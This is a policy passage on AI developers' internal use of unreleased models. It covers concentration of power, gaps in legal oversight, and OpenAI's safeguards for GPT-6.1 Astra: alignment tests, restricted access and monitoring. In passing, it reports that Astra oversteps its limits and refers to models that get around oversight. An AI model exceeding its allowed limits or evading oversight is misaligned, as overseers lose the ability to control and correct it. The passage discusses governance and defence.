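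A company also has strong reasons to keep using a model it won't sell. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A model that can do such work may also speed up the company's own research. If only a few developers can use the best models, they gain an advantage over everyone else. Business Standard reports that on November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a transfer of power from states to a small number of companies and individuals, and called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight of advanced models.

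Oversight is harder when a model is used only inside the company, because customers can't report its failures and independent researchers need the developer's permission to test it. Legal requirements only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, a restriction that would apply before any release.

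A stricter approach to internal use could include the safeguards OpenAI adopted for Astra. The company requires a model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it as a programming agent, first gives access to a restricted group, and monitors all of the model's work with tools. If a model has failed the standard for customers, OpenAI could also require a written decision on which internal tasks are still acceptable and have that decision reviewed by the outside evaluators it has promised to admit. Some internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra may still be justified, since researchers have to run it to find out why it oversteps its limits. They can do that in an isolated environment, without giving it access to the code that will train its successor.
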